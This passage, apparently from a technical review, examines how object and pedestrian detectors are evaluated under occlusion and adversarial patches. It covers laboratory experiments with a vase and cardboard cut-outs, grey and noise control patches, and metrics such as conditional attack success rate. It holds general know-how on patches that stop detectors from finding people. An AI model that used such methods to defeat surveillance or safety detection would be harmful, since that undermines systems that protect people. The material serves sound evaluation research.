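SSD and SSDlite found the most people at high occlusion levels, but also produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as Mask R-CNN. In one image of a partly hidden person, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, one of them correct with a confidence of 88%. SSD returned 84 boxes, one of them correct with a confidence of 22%. SSD would have missed this person at the confidence thresholds of 0.4 or 0.5 common in patch studies, so its high count of people found includes boxes that a working system would discard.

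mAP largely hides this difference. It ranks boxes by confidence, so false detections that score lower than the correct ones cost nothing, however many there are.

The benchmark is small for comparing individual levels. If a detector finds half of 55 people, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so the general decline is credible, but small differences between neighbouring levels could be due to chance. Mask R-CNN also helped to set the occlusion levels on which it was tested. This might have favoured it slightly, although the manual checks covered the high levels at which it came first.

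### Which part of the body is hidden

Gilroy and colleagues split their images by whether the person's head was visible and retested three of the detectors. Performance fell as occlusion increased in both groups.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent test, found that the legs matter more. It covered eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, and 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. For each of 17 joints, it compared the miss rate when the joint was hidden with the miss rate when it was visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The pattern was the same for pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant people don't fully explain it.

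These figures do not isolate the effect of hiding a single joint. A car that hides an ankle often hides the knee as well, and the legs are a much larger part of the body than the head. The head figure also mixes occlusion by objects with the direction a person faces, because a joint counts as hidden even when the person's own body covers it. The nose of someone walking away from the camera counts as hidden, but the detectors found people seen from behind more reliably than people facing the camera.

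The effect of a hidden ankle also varied greatly between detectors:

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Increase when the left ankle is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 points |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 points |
| YOLOv12-X | 18.9% | 32.9 points |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8% | 32.7 points |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on CityPersons | 22.9% | 20.9 points |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 points |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 points |
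| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 points |

The average joint was hidden in 39% of the pedestrians. If the left ankle was hidden equally often, YOLOv12-X missed about 6% of the pedestrians whose left ankle was visible and about 39% of those whose left ankle was hidden.

The miss rate also depends on the score threshold. YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of all pedestrians when every box counted, however low its score, and 51.3% when the threshold was 0.75.

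### Visible-part and whole-body boxes

Some of these misses may come from the scoring. The two standard YOLOv12 models were trained on COCO, whose boxes cover only what is visible, while EuroCity's boxes cover the whole body, including the annotator's estimate of the hidden part.

Suppose a person's whole-body box is 100 pixels high and 41 wide, and a car hides the lower half. A detector trained on visible parts draws a box exactly around the upper half, 50 pixels high and equally wide. The two boxes share 2,050 pixels and together cover 4,100, so the IoU is 0.5. Feifel and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5, so under their rule the detector has missed the person, even though its box fits everything the camera could see. Khoshkdahan and colleagues accept an IoU of exactly 0.5, but a box one pixel shorter would fail their rule too. If the true box instead covers only the visible half, a detector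 that correctly infers the whole body also gets an IoU of 0.5.

Hidden legs shorten a visible-part box a great deal, a hidden head shortens it slightly, and a hidden wrist hardly changes it. Scoring could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of hidden legs. The YOLOv12-S results fit this explanation, because further training on CityPersons, which has whole-body boxes, reduced the effect of a hidden ankle from 32.7 points to 20.9, even though the overall miss rate rose. But scoring is unlikely to be the only cause, because Cascade R-CNN, trained on CityPersons, also did worse with hidden legs than with a hidden head.

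Detectors can learn to draw whole-body boxes around partly hidden people. When Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x on KITTI's whole-body boxes, the median predicted box had almost exactly the right height at every occlusion level. But 15% of the boxes around largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of those around visible pedestrians.

The choice between whole-body and visible-part boxes affects mAP even more than it affects detection at an IoU of 0.5. If 30% of a person's height is hidden and the detector boxes the visible part perfectly, the IoU with a whole-body box is 0.7. That meets only five of the ten IoU thresholds that mAP averages over, so mAP falls even though the detector found the person. An evaluator should therefore use the kind of ground-truth box that the detector was trained to predict, or report separately how many misses had a correctly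 placed box around the visible part.

### What hides the person

When one pedestrian partly hides another, non-maximum suppression can cause a miss by removing one of their boxes. Suppose the two boxes are the same size and the person in front stands a quarter of a box width to one side. The boxes have an IoU of 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5 that Feifel and colleagues use, so suppression will reject the lower-scoring box as a duplicate even if the detector finds both people. A tree trunk covering the same three-quarters of the rear person's box cannot cause this kind of miss because it has no "person" box of its own.

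The obstacle's appearance also matters. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested image classifiers, which name the object in a cropped photograph but do not have to find it. The researchers covered more than half of each object with various materials. ResNeXt-50, an older type of network, named 57% of the objects correctly behind black boxes, 51% behind random noise and 27% behind boxes with a zebra print. Swin, a transformer, scored 79%, 77% and 76% with the same three coverings. Zebra was one of the 23 possible answers, so the print may have suggested a wrong answer as well as hiding the object.

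Fences and foliage, which leave many small gaps, are another difficult case. At high occlusion levels, Swin was about as accurate as human observers when solid grey boxes hid part of the image, but clearly less accurate than they were when grids or lines hid the same share. The patterns with the smallest pieces reduced its accuracy the most. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that small pieces contaminate many of the squares a transformer divides an image into, whereas a solid box fills some squares and leaves the others unaffected.

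The classifiers ranked in much the same order with artificial obstacles as with real ones, but their accuracies differed. With more than half of the object hidden, Swin's accuracy was 59% for real obstacles and 79% for pasted black boxes. The real obstacles were in different photographs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, pasted boxes seem adequate for choosing between models but not for predicting how often a model will fail on the street.

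### What even an ideal recogniser would lose

Kassaw and colleagues point out that even an optimal model may lose accuracy under occlusion, because the image contains less information. A lower detection rate for partly hidden people therefore does not by itself show that a detector is weak.

Uncovering an object can never lower the best achievable accuracy, because the best possible recogniser for partly covered images could ignore the extra pixels and answer as before. Uncovering the object raises that accuracy whenever the extra pixels settle a case that was ambiguous. For example, suppose 100 camera views show only a woollen hat above the roof of a car, and 70 of the hats are on people and 30 on posts. If the views look identical, the best strategy is always to answer "person", which is wrong 30 times however much the recogniser is trained.

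Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for real photographs, so Kassaw and colleagues used human accuracy as an estimate. Twenty volunteers each labelled 200 images from a set of 552, and the researchers excluded the two who did worst compared with others on the same images. The strongest model was a version of Swin.

| Share of the object hidden | People | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% |
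| Up to 50% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| More than 50% | 80.0% | 77.2% |

From the first row to the last, people lost 14.7 points and Swin lost 16.8, so most of Swin's loss seems to come from missing information. The remaining gap of 2.8 points is small, about five of the 184 images at each level. But people are not perfect at recognising objects, so a better model might still beat both. The volunteers and the model also worked from sharp, fairly large crops centred on the object, which is easier than finding a small pedestrian in a street scene.

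### A black rectangle of increasing size

Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, placed a black rectangle inside the box around each object and enlarged it in small steps from 0% to 80% of the box area, leaving the rest of each photograph unchanged. They measured how well their model estimated which way the object was facing, not whether it detected the object, and they gave the model the object's location in advance. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 30° of the truth.

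| Share of the box covered | Correct orientation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

Accuracy fell by only 5 points as coverage rose from 0% to 40%, but by almost 24 points as it rose from 70% to 80%. The model's training may partly explain this difference. Half of its later training images had one or two patches, each covering 5–30% of the crop, so its training included coverage of up to 60% but never 80%.

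The same model was right 63.0% of the time when more realistic obstacles hid 60–80% of the object, and 44.0% of the time when a rectangle covered 70% of the box. The two levels of occlusion are not exactly equivalent, because the 60–80% is a share of the object's area and the 70% is a share of the box's area.

The drop beyond 50% occlusion in the Gilroy benchmark suggests that detection follows a similar curve. If it does, the same patch will have a larger covering effect on a person who is already half hidden than on one in full view, and measurements on unobstructed people will underestimate the effect for people behind cars.

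## Laboratory tests with blank and random patches

In street photographs, distance, occlusion and light change together. In a laboratory, an experimenter can hold all three constant, swap only the patch, and measure every rate needed to separate the effect of covering the object from the effect of the patch's pattern. Two experiments came close to this, one with a vase and a sheet of Plexiglas and the other with cardboard people and a screen.

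### A vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed their vase through the patched Plexiglas sheet in 20 scenes. They varied the distance from the sheet to the vase (1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches), the lamp (halogen or LED) and the position of the patch (central or slightly to the right). In each scene they recorded 500 frames with each of four patches and ran YOLOv2 on every frame. They kept white balance, exposure and focus fixed so that the camera could not adjust to a bright or dark patch.

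The neutral patch was a square of white copy paper. The three adversarial patches came from the code of Thys and colleagues:

- ImageNet (O) aims to lower the objectness score, and its training images were vase photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.
- ImageNet (C×O) used the same photographs but aims to lower objectness multiplied by the class score for "vase".
- Composite (C×O) also aims to lower that product, with photographs from a second collection added.

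Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero objected to the usual practice of reporting only the share of frames in which an attack succeeds, because it ignores how well the detector does without a patch. They proposed this score instead:

S(P, E) = average over all scenes e in E of [f(none, e) − f(P, e)] / n

Here f(none, e) is the number of detections in scene e without a patch, f(P, e) is the number with patch P, and n is the number of frames, 500. The score is the detection rate without a patch minus the rate with the patch, averaged over scenes. It is 1 if YOLOv2 always detects the bare vase and never detects the patched one, and negative if YOLOv2 detects the vase more often with the patch on average.

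The score for Composite follows from the published counts. Without a patch, YOLOv2 detected the vase 1,883 times under the halogen lamp and 2,000 times under the LED lamp. The same clean recordings are used for both patch positions, so the clean total is 2 × 3,883 = 7,766 out of 10,000. With Composite in place, the four combinations of lamp and position gave 27, 946, 206 and 1,228 detections, a total of 2,407. The score is therefore (7,766 − 2,407) / 10,000 = 0.536, which matches the published value.

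| Patch | Detections (20 scenes) | Score | Score minus white paper's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,766 | 0 | – |
| White paper | 5,359 | 0.241 | 0 |
| ImageNet (O) | 6,419 | 0.135 | −0.106 |
| ImageNet (C×O) | 3,527 | 0.424 | 0.183 |
| Composite (C×O) | 2,407 | 0.536 | 0.295 |

White paper's score measures the covering effect, and the last column shows the pattern effect. A little under half of Composite's score comes from covering the vase. ImageNet (O) hid the vase less often than blank paper did, although its positive score makes it look like a weak attack.

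Subtracting the control does not change the ranking of the three adversarial patches, because it lowers each patch's value by the same 0.241. The subtraction matters more when comparing distances, lamps or detectors, because the covering effect differs between them.

With the patch in the centre, the LED lamp on and the vase 15 inches behind the sheet, YOLOv2 reported a vase in all 500 frames with ImageNet (O) and in none with white paper, although both squares hid the same part of the vase. YOLOv2 may have classified the patch itself as a vase. The published count is of "vase" detections, with no stated check that the box was in the right place, and YOLOv2 sometimes labelled the two C×O patches as phones or remote controls, and ImageNet (O) as a wider range of objects. An IoU requirement would have settled whether the detections were of the vase or the patch.

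### The patch hides more as the vase moves back

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero kept the patch at a fixed distance from the camera so that its own distance could not affect its performance. The patch therefore had the same number of pixels in every scene. But the lines of sight past its edges spread out behind the sheet, so it hid a wider region the farther back the vase stood. By similar triangles, a 2-inch square 5 inches from the camera covers a width of

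w = 2(5 + D)/5 inches

at a vase D inches behind the sheet. That is 2.4 inches at D = 1 and 10 inches at D = 20. The table gives detection rates for each distance, averaged over both lamps and both positions, with the two effects for Composite in percentage points.

| Vase behind sheet | Width covered | No patch | White paper | Composite | Covering effect | Pattern effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
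| 1 in | 2.4 in | 18% | 99% | 21% | −81 | 78 |
| 5 in | 4 in | 90% | 91% | 38% | 0 | 52 |
| 10 in | 6 in | 100% | 48% | 37% | 52 | 11 |
| 15 in | 8 in | 80% | 25% | 24% | 55 | 1 |
| 20 in | 10 in | 100% | 6% | 0% | 94 | 6 |

The effect of the patch's pattern falls from 52 points at 5 inches to 6 at 20 inches. Over the same range, the gap between the "no patch" and "Composite" columns grows from 52 points to 100, but almost all of the gap at 20 inches comes from the patch covering part of the object. Comparing only those two columns would make the attack appear to get stronger with distance.

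The experiment can't measure a pattern effect at 20 inches, so it doesn't show that the pattern lost its power there. White paper had already reduced detection to 6%, so no pattern could have lowered it by more than 6 points, and Composite lowered it by the full 6. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspected that occlusion was the main reason for the misses beyond 10 inches and called for further tests.

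The smaller size of the distant vase does not explain these misses on its own, because under the LED lamp YOLOv2 found the bare vase in every frame at 5, 10, 15 and 20 inches. With white paper in the centre, it found the vase in 500, 456, 0 and 0 frames at those distances. A small vase may still be easier to hide than a large one when the same share is covered, but this design can't test that.

To keep the covered width at 4 inches, the patch would have to be 3.3 inches wide at D = 1 and 0.8 inches wide at D = 20. An experimenter who tried several patch sizes at every distance could measure the effect of distance at a fixed covered width, and the effect of covered width at a fixed distance. Sticking the patch to the vase is simpler, because the two then shrink together in the image, as a person and the patch they are wearing do.

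### White paper that helps the detector

The negative covering effect at 1 inch means that YOLOv2 found the vase far more often with paper in front of it. Without a patch, it found the vase in 182 of 500 frames under the halogen lamp and in none under the LED lamp, but with white paper it found the vase in 1,979 of 2,000 frames. At this position the vase was 6 inches from a wide-angle lens, where the frame covered a height of only about 9 inches, so the vase probably filled much of the frame. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that YOLOv2 performs poorly on very large objects and that an ordinary obstruction somehow gives it enough context.

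The 1-inch scenes distort the average covering and pattern effects. White paper's overall covering effect is 0.241, but it is −0.81 at 1 inch and averages 0.50 at the other four distances. The 1-inch scenes also account for more than half of Composite's average pattern effect. Without them, Composite's score rises from 0.54 to 0.68, but its pattern effect falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

The pattern effect of 78 points at 1 inch is also of little use to an attacker. Composite prevented detection much better than white paper did, but the detector found the vase about as rarely with no patch at all. Liang and colleagues condition on the control instead of subtracting it, but that would not remove these scenes either, because the detector could find the vase behind the white paper. An evaluator has to check the clean detection rate separately.

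Another weakness is that the score counts every box, even when several are drawn around the same vase in one frame. In one scene at 1 inch, ImageNet (C×O) produced 955 vase detections in 500 frames, a detection rate of 191%, because YOLOv2 drew one box around the upper part of the vase and another around the lower part. If each frame can count only once, the patch's overall score rises from 0.424 to about 0.47. If a detection also needs an IoU above 0.5, boxes around half a vase don't count, and the score could rise to 0.52.

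Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded the bare vase only in the centre and reused those counts for the right-hand scenes, so half of every score compares two arrangements that differ in more than the patch. The pattern effect doesn't have this problem, because they recorded both white paper and the adversarial patches in the right-hand position, and the clean rate cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

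### Two lamps and 500 nearly identical frames

All four patches had higher scores under the halogen lamp than under the brighter LED lamp, although Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had expected the opposite. Composite scored 0.71 with halogen and 0.37 with LED, so the halogen lamp seems to have made the pattern about twice as effective.

White paper's score differed by nearly as much, 0.39 under the halogen lamp and 0.09 under the LED lamp, which leaves pattern effects of 0.31 and 0.28. Without the 1-inch scenes, the pattern effect is slightly larger under the LED lamp (0.20 against 0.15). The lamp mainly changed how much covering the vase hurt detection, probably because the vase was already harder to detect under the halogen lamp. At 5 inches and beyond, YOLOv2 found the bare vase in 85% of the halogen frames and all of the LED frames, so a smaller disturbance could have pushed it below the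 detection threshold under the halogen lamp.

The large number of frames makes the results seem more certain than they are. Nothing moved during a recording, so its 500 frames are near-copies of one picture. In 59 of the 90 recordings, the count was exactly 0 or 500. More frames would have measured camera noise more precisely, but would not have shown what happens if the vase stands an inch to the left.

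The paper's statistics don't help much. Its bootstrap intervals cover 68%, or about one standard deviation, though the paper describes them as roughly two. The intervals for the two C×O patches excluded zero, but in a second test no patch score differed significantly from zero.

A simpler check is to compare Composite with white paper scene by scene. YOLOv2 found the vase less often with Composite in 10 scenes, more often in one and equally often in nine. If the pattern made no difference, a split as lopsided as 10 to 1 would occur about 1% of the time. But each patch stayed in place while the lamp changed, so the scenes come in pairs. Combining the scenes in each pair gives 7 to 1 with two ties, and a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The pattern probably mattered, and in some scenes the difference was very large, but these 10,000 frames are weaker evidence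 than they appear.

The confidence scores are even harder to interpret, because the paper averages them only over successful detections. At 5 inches, under the LED lamp and with the patch to the right, Composite cut the number of detections from 500 to 247. The average confidence was 0.928 both with and without the patch. Counting each miss as zero would have given an average of about 0.46 with the patch.

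### Cardboard people and a screen

Swapping printed patches by hand takes time and shifts their position slightly, and a human volunteer's pose varies slightly between tests. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* avoids these problems by putting a flat screen on life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen shows one patch after another in exactly the same place.

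Wu and colleagues had used a small-scale version of this idea, which they called paper dolls. They printed photographs of people, laid paper patches on them and photographed the result. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than as posters held by real people, and much worse than in digital tests. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from the imaging process (pixelation, compression and the camera's processing) rather than from anything specific to large posters.

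The screen experiment covered distances of 2 to 9 m and angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° above or below. The researchers compared the trained patches with two controls, a black screen and random noise. They averaged the highest detection score from each frame. Frames in which the person falls below the threshold still contribute their low scores, so this measure doesn't have the vase paper's problem with confidence.

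However, the same average score can correspond to different detection rates. An average of 0.5 could mean that the detector gave the person a score close to 1 in half of the frames and close to 0 in the rest, or that it gave a score close to 0.5 in every frame. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would miss the person in half of the frames in the first case and in almost none in the second.

The black screen also seems to serve as the "no patch" condition. If so, the screen hides part of the cut-out in every condition, and the experiment can estimate the effect of the pattern but not the effect of covering the cut-out. An extra recording with the screen removed would provide the missing detection rate for the uncovered cut-out.

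The screen moved with the cut-out, so it hid the same share of the body at every distance. This makes the distance results much easier to interpret than those for the vase. At longer distances, scores fell with the neutral patches and the trained patches had less effect, as one would expect when the person and the pattern cover fewer pixels.

The sudden spikes in attack performance at certain distances remain unexplained. The vase experiment showed a similar irregularity without a patch. Under the halogen lamp, YOLOv2 found the bare vase in all 500 frames at 10 inches, in 298 at 15 inches and in 499 at 20 inches. A spike in a patch's curve could therefore come from the scene, so the first check should be whether the neutral patches' curves jump at the same distance. Repeating the measurement with the camera a few centimetres nearer and farther would show whether the spike depends on the distance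 or on one particular view.

The researchers expected a V-shaped curve as the angle changed, with the attack strongest straight on. The results followed this pattern only roughly, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. These results apply to flat targets, since the cut-outs were cardboard. Seen from 45° to the side, a cut-out and its screen both appear 71% as wide, whereas a real person turned by 45° looks about as wide as before and shows a different outline. The researchers' own trials with real people had only partial success.

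### What a screen and a laboratory leave out

A screen produces its own light, while a printed patch reflects the light around it. In a dim room, the screen stays bright, but the paper darkens along with the person holding it. Direct sun washes out a screen but not paper.

Displaying patches on a screen also avoids printing, so the researchers dropped the penalty that patch training often includes for colours a printer can't reproduce. Shack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, found that a printed patch looked less saturated in a photograph than in the original file, and that its appearance depended heavily on the camera and the surroundings. A patch can lose its effect entirely when printed. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes a patch that hid a cup from Faster R-CNN when pasted in digitally, but when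 the same pattern was on a printed sticker, the detector found the cup with a confidence of 1.0. A screen test could easily miss this kind of failure, so its results are closer to a best case for the attacker than to a forecast for printed patches.

The black-screen control is also imperfect because a lit pattern differs from a black screen in brightness as well as design, so part of the pattern's apparent effect may come from the light. Random noise is closer to the pattern in brightness, but not in texture.

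Wu and colleagues used a cleverer control in their poster tests: their own YOLOv2 patch held upside down. It has the same colours, brightness and shapes as the upright patch, but it hid people poorly, which suggests that the detectors were responding to the particular arrangement and not just to a colourful poster. An upside-down patch might still hide people to some extent, so this control could understate the effect of the pattern, but that is a safer error than overstating it. Adding this control to a test that displays patches on a screen would take a few seconds.

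The room also limits the range of camera distances. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m person is 850 pixels tall at 2 m and 189 pixels tall at 9 m, so even the farthest cut-out appears larger than a pedestrian 10 m from a car. Shrinking the frames by a factor of 4.4 before detection would make a cut-out at 9 m appear as small as a person at 40 m. This would imitate the loss of pixels but not haze, low sun or the blur of a moving camera.

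Most of the physical results concern YOLOv2, the detector the patches were trained against. The researchers also tried other detectors in the laboratory, but say the results were not good enough to report. Reporting those failures would have been useful, because the paper's digital tests suggest that the patches transfer fairly well to several other detectors.

### How much different detectors lose to a random patch

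For the digital tests, the researchers pasted patches onto photographs from INRIA Person, a collection that mostly shows people at full length, and ran eight detectors on the results. AdvPatch is a patch that Thys and colleagues trained against YOLOv2. Clean AP is 100 for every detector, so the drop in AP with random noise is analogous to the covering effect, and the further drop with AdvPatch is analogous to the pattern effect.

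| Detector | AP, random noise | AP, AdvPatch | Total fall | Covering | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23 | 24.97 | 75 | 8 | 67 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 65 | 8 | 57 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 67 | 6 | 61 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 26 | 3 | 23 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 27 | 5 | 22 |
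| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 49 | 22 | 26 |

AdvPatch has similar pattern effects on DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, and YOLOv5m, at 26 and 23 points. DETR appears almost twice as vulnerable by total fall, with a loss of 49 points against 26, largely because noise alone lowered its score by 22 points and YOLOv5m's by only 3. DETR's greater sensitivity to having anything pasted over the person accounts for 19 of the 23 points that separate the two detectors in total fall.

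The control can also show that the pattern affected two models differently even though their total losses were similar. YOLOv5m lost 26 points and YOLOv5l lost 25, but the pattern accounts for 23 points of the loss in YOLOv5m and only 11 in YOLOv5l.

Some of the variation in the covering column may come from the labels. As in the original work of Thys and colleagues, the "true" boxes are each detector's own output on the clean photographs, so every clean AP is 100 and each detector is tested on a different set of people. A detector that found small or half-hidden people in the clean photographs may lose more detections when a patch covers part of each person than one that found only the easy cases. A high covering effect could thus partly reflect better detection on clean images. Using human annotations would test all eight detectors on the same set of people.

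Wu and colleagues did use human annotations, on photographs from COCO. Random noise lowered AP by 20 to 26 points for four versions of Faster R-CNN but by only 10 to 12 for four versions of YOLO, whereas on INRIA, Faster R-CNN had lost less than YOLOv2.

| Detector (COCO photographs) | Clean | Random noise | Grey | Patch trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 21.1 |
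| Same network, retrained | 78.7 | 58.2 | 49.6 | 19.0 |
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 |

The networks in the first two rows have the same design and the same clean AP, but noise lowered AP by 26 points for one and 20 for the other. Chance in training can shift the covering effect by that much, so differences of a few points between detectors in the covering column of the INRIA table may mean very little.

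The patch trained on YOLOv2 lowers AP by 58 points on R50-C4 and by 53 on YOLOv2 itself. Subtracting the loss from random noise reverses the order, leaving 32 points for R50-C4 and 41 for YOLOv2. Without this control, anyone studying whether patches transfer between detectors could easily draw the wrong conclusion, particularly since YOLOv2 starts with a lower AP and so has fewer points to lose.

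The choice of photographs probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, tested 28 detectors on both collections, with patches three-quarters as wide as the shorter side of each person's box. Noise patches had a negligible effect on INRIA and a much larger one on COCO. Many people in COCO are only partly visible, some with only a hand showing, and a patch is more likely to cover the last useful evidence of such a person. The covering effect therefore depends on the photographs as well as the detector, so a measurement from one collection can't simply be subtracted from results on another.

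In the same tests, all 28 detectors seemed sensitive to patches of exactly mid-grey, halfway between black and white. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training, when software often fills the empty margins of images with this shade. A detector may have learned that mid-grey areas never contain anything. If so, a mid-grey control would overstate the covering effect and understate the pattern effect. Grey lowered AP more than noise did on every detector that Wu and colleagues tested, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

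A safer control is to average over several shades. Bayer, Becker and colleagues used 11 grey levels in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) and defined a patch's strength as the AP with grey patches minus the AP with the adversarial patch. They also fixed the random choices that determine patch placement, so the test images differed only in what the patches showed. For YOLOv10, clean AP was 0.59 and grey AP was 0.52, with a standard deviation below 0.01. Given that spread, a single unusual shade could lie at most about 0.035 below the other ten. Mid-grey therefore did not lower AP drastically more than the other shades in this test, although the patches were smaller than in 2024 and only about half of the people carried one. The drop of 0.07 from clean to grey AP would also be larger if everyone carried a patch.

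## A grey control patch and the conditional success rate

A drop in mean average precision (mAP) shows how much worse a detector performed over a whole dataset, but not which targets it stopped detecting. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports an mAP of 34.15% without patches and 6.38% to 13.50% with adversarial ones. Control patches generally lowered mAP less, and the study concludes that the adversarial patterns caused most of the drop. But mAP can't show whether the detector would have missed the same vehicles with control patches in place.

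Liang and colleagues compared six detectors with five small vision-language models. For each image, they counted an attack as successful only if the model still found the person when a grey square replaced the adversarial patch.

### The photographs and the patch size

Liang and colleagues kept only photographs of exactly one person so that each image would have a yes-or-no result. Their validation set has 331 images: 155 from COCO, 135 from Pascal VOC and 41 from AdvT-Shirt-1K, a collection of people in shirts with adversarial patterns. The researchers treated these shirts as ordinary clothing because the patterns targeted older detectors and every model detected at least 95% of the wearers. They trained the patches on 1,324 other images from the same collections. A second test set, not used in training, contains 999 daytime street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, taken from a moving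 vehicle.

Each patch is a square over the centre of the person, with a side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. If the box has width w and height h, and the person is upright, the patch covers

(0.5w)² / (wh) = 0.25 × w/h

of the box area. For a typical standing person, with a width-to-height ratio of 0.4, that is 10%. For someone who is sitting down or cut off at the waist, the box may be square, and the same rule gives 25%. The occlusion level therefore varies between photographs, although the grey and adversarial patches always match within each one.

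The researchers also tried patches with sides 0.25, 0.75 and 1 times the shorter side of the box, which cover 2.5%, 22.5% and 40% of the standing person's box. Larger patches generally did more damage, but not every increase in size added to it.

### Raw, subtracted and conditional rates

The conditional attack success rate (cASR) takes four steps to compute:

1. Paste a grey square over the person in every image and run the model.
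2. Keep the images in which at least one of the model's boxes has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the true box. These are the grey survivors.
3. In those images, replace the grey square with the adversarial patch, at the same size and in the same place, and run the model again.
4. Count the images in which no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 any more, and divide by the number of grey survivors.

Suppose three models process the same 100 images, and the adversarial patch never reveals a person whom the model missed behind the grey one.

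| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected with grey patch | 60 | 95 | 50 |
| Detected with adversarial patch | 24 | 50 | 30 |
| Raw ASR | 76% | 50% | 70% |
| Pattern effect (subtraction) | 36 points | 45 points | 20 points |
| cASR | 60% | 47% | 40% |

For model A, raw ASR is 100 − 24 = 76%, the pattern effect is 60 − 24 = 36 points, and cASR is 36/60 = 60%. Model A is the most vulnerable by raw ASR and cASR, but model B is the most vulnerable by pattern effect. Model C has a much higher raw ASR than B only because it misses half of the people behind the plain grey patch. It is the least vulnerable of the three by the other two measures.

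The rankings differ because the grey patch causes the models to lose different numbers of detections. Two models with the same detection rate under the grey patch rank in the same order on all three measures.

Liang and colleagues object to subtraction because it can understate the pattern's effect when the grey patch already causes many misses. Model A has only 60 detections left with the grey patch, so its pattern effect can't exceed 60 points. In the vase experiment at 20 inches, the strongest patch had a pattern effect of only 6 points, but its conditional rate would be 100% because it removed every detection that remained with white paper.

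Both figures are correct. Subtraction gives the number of extra misses the pattern causes per 100 images, which is what matters to the operator of a surveillance camera. cASR gives the chance that the pattern prevents a detection that the grey square would not have prevented, which is a better measure of the pattern itself. However, a cASR of 100% may come from very few images, so it should be reported with the number of images in which the object was still detected with the grey square.

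*InfraPatch* (2026), a study of patches on infrared images, reports its denominators but conditions on the images that a model gets right without any patch. This removes the model's ordinary errors but not the effect of covering part of the image. If model C found 96 people without a patch, including the 30 it finds with the adversarial one, its ASR on those images would be 66/96 = 69%, almost the same as its raw ASR. This matters less in *InfraPatch* because its attacks must produce one particular wrong answer, which covering part of an image seldom does by accident.

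### Images that change in the other direction

Insecticide researchers have a similar problem, because some insects die without any poison. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation*, a study of mosquitoes, corrects for them with Abbott's formula:

corrected mortality = (T − C) / (100 − C)

where T is the percentage that died with the poison and C the percentage that died without it. If T is the miss rate with the adversarial patch and C the miss rate with the grey one, model A gives (76 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 60%, the same as its cASR.

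Abbott's formula and the cASR agree only if every person missed behind the grey patch is also missed behind the adversarial one. Suppose model A finds 6 of the 40 people it missed behind the grey patch when they are behind the adversarial patch. Its raw ASR falls to 70%, its pattern effect to 30 points and Abbott's formula to 50%. Its cASR stays at 60% because it counts only people detected behind the grey patch.

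cASR therefore counts changes in one direction only, and even a harmless patch can get a positive score. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 people behind grey squares and also 90 behind white ones, but 5 of the people are different. Subtraction correctly gives zero. Treating white as the "attack" gives a cASR of 5/90, or 5.6%.

Neutral patches do differ in this way. Wu and colleagues used part of a Georges Seurat painting as a control because it resembled their best patch. It lowered YOLOv2's AP to 43.4, compared with 48.0 for plain grey, although nobody had optimised it to fool a detector. Such differences could produce a low cASR. To account for this, testers can put a second neutral patch through the same four steps and report its cASR as a baseline. Liang and colleagues did not do this.

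### Tight boxes under a grey patch

Liang and colleagues argue that the models that lose the most detections to the grey patch are the most precise ones, not the weakest. When something covers the middle of the target, a tight box loses overlap with the true box, while a loose one keeps enough overlap to count as a detection. Raw ASR would then penalise models for drawing accurate boxes.

In one example, a person's box is 100 pixels tall and 40 wide, and the grey square is 20 pixels tall and begins 40 pixels below the top of the head. A model that follows visible outlines closely may end its box where the square begins, which gives an IoU of 0.4 and a miss. A cruder model might draw a box 20% too tall and 20% too wide, with an IoU of 0.69, whether or not the square is there.

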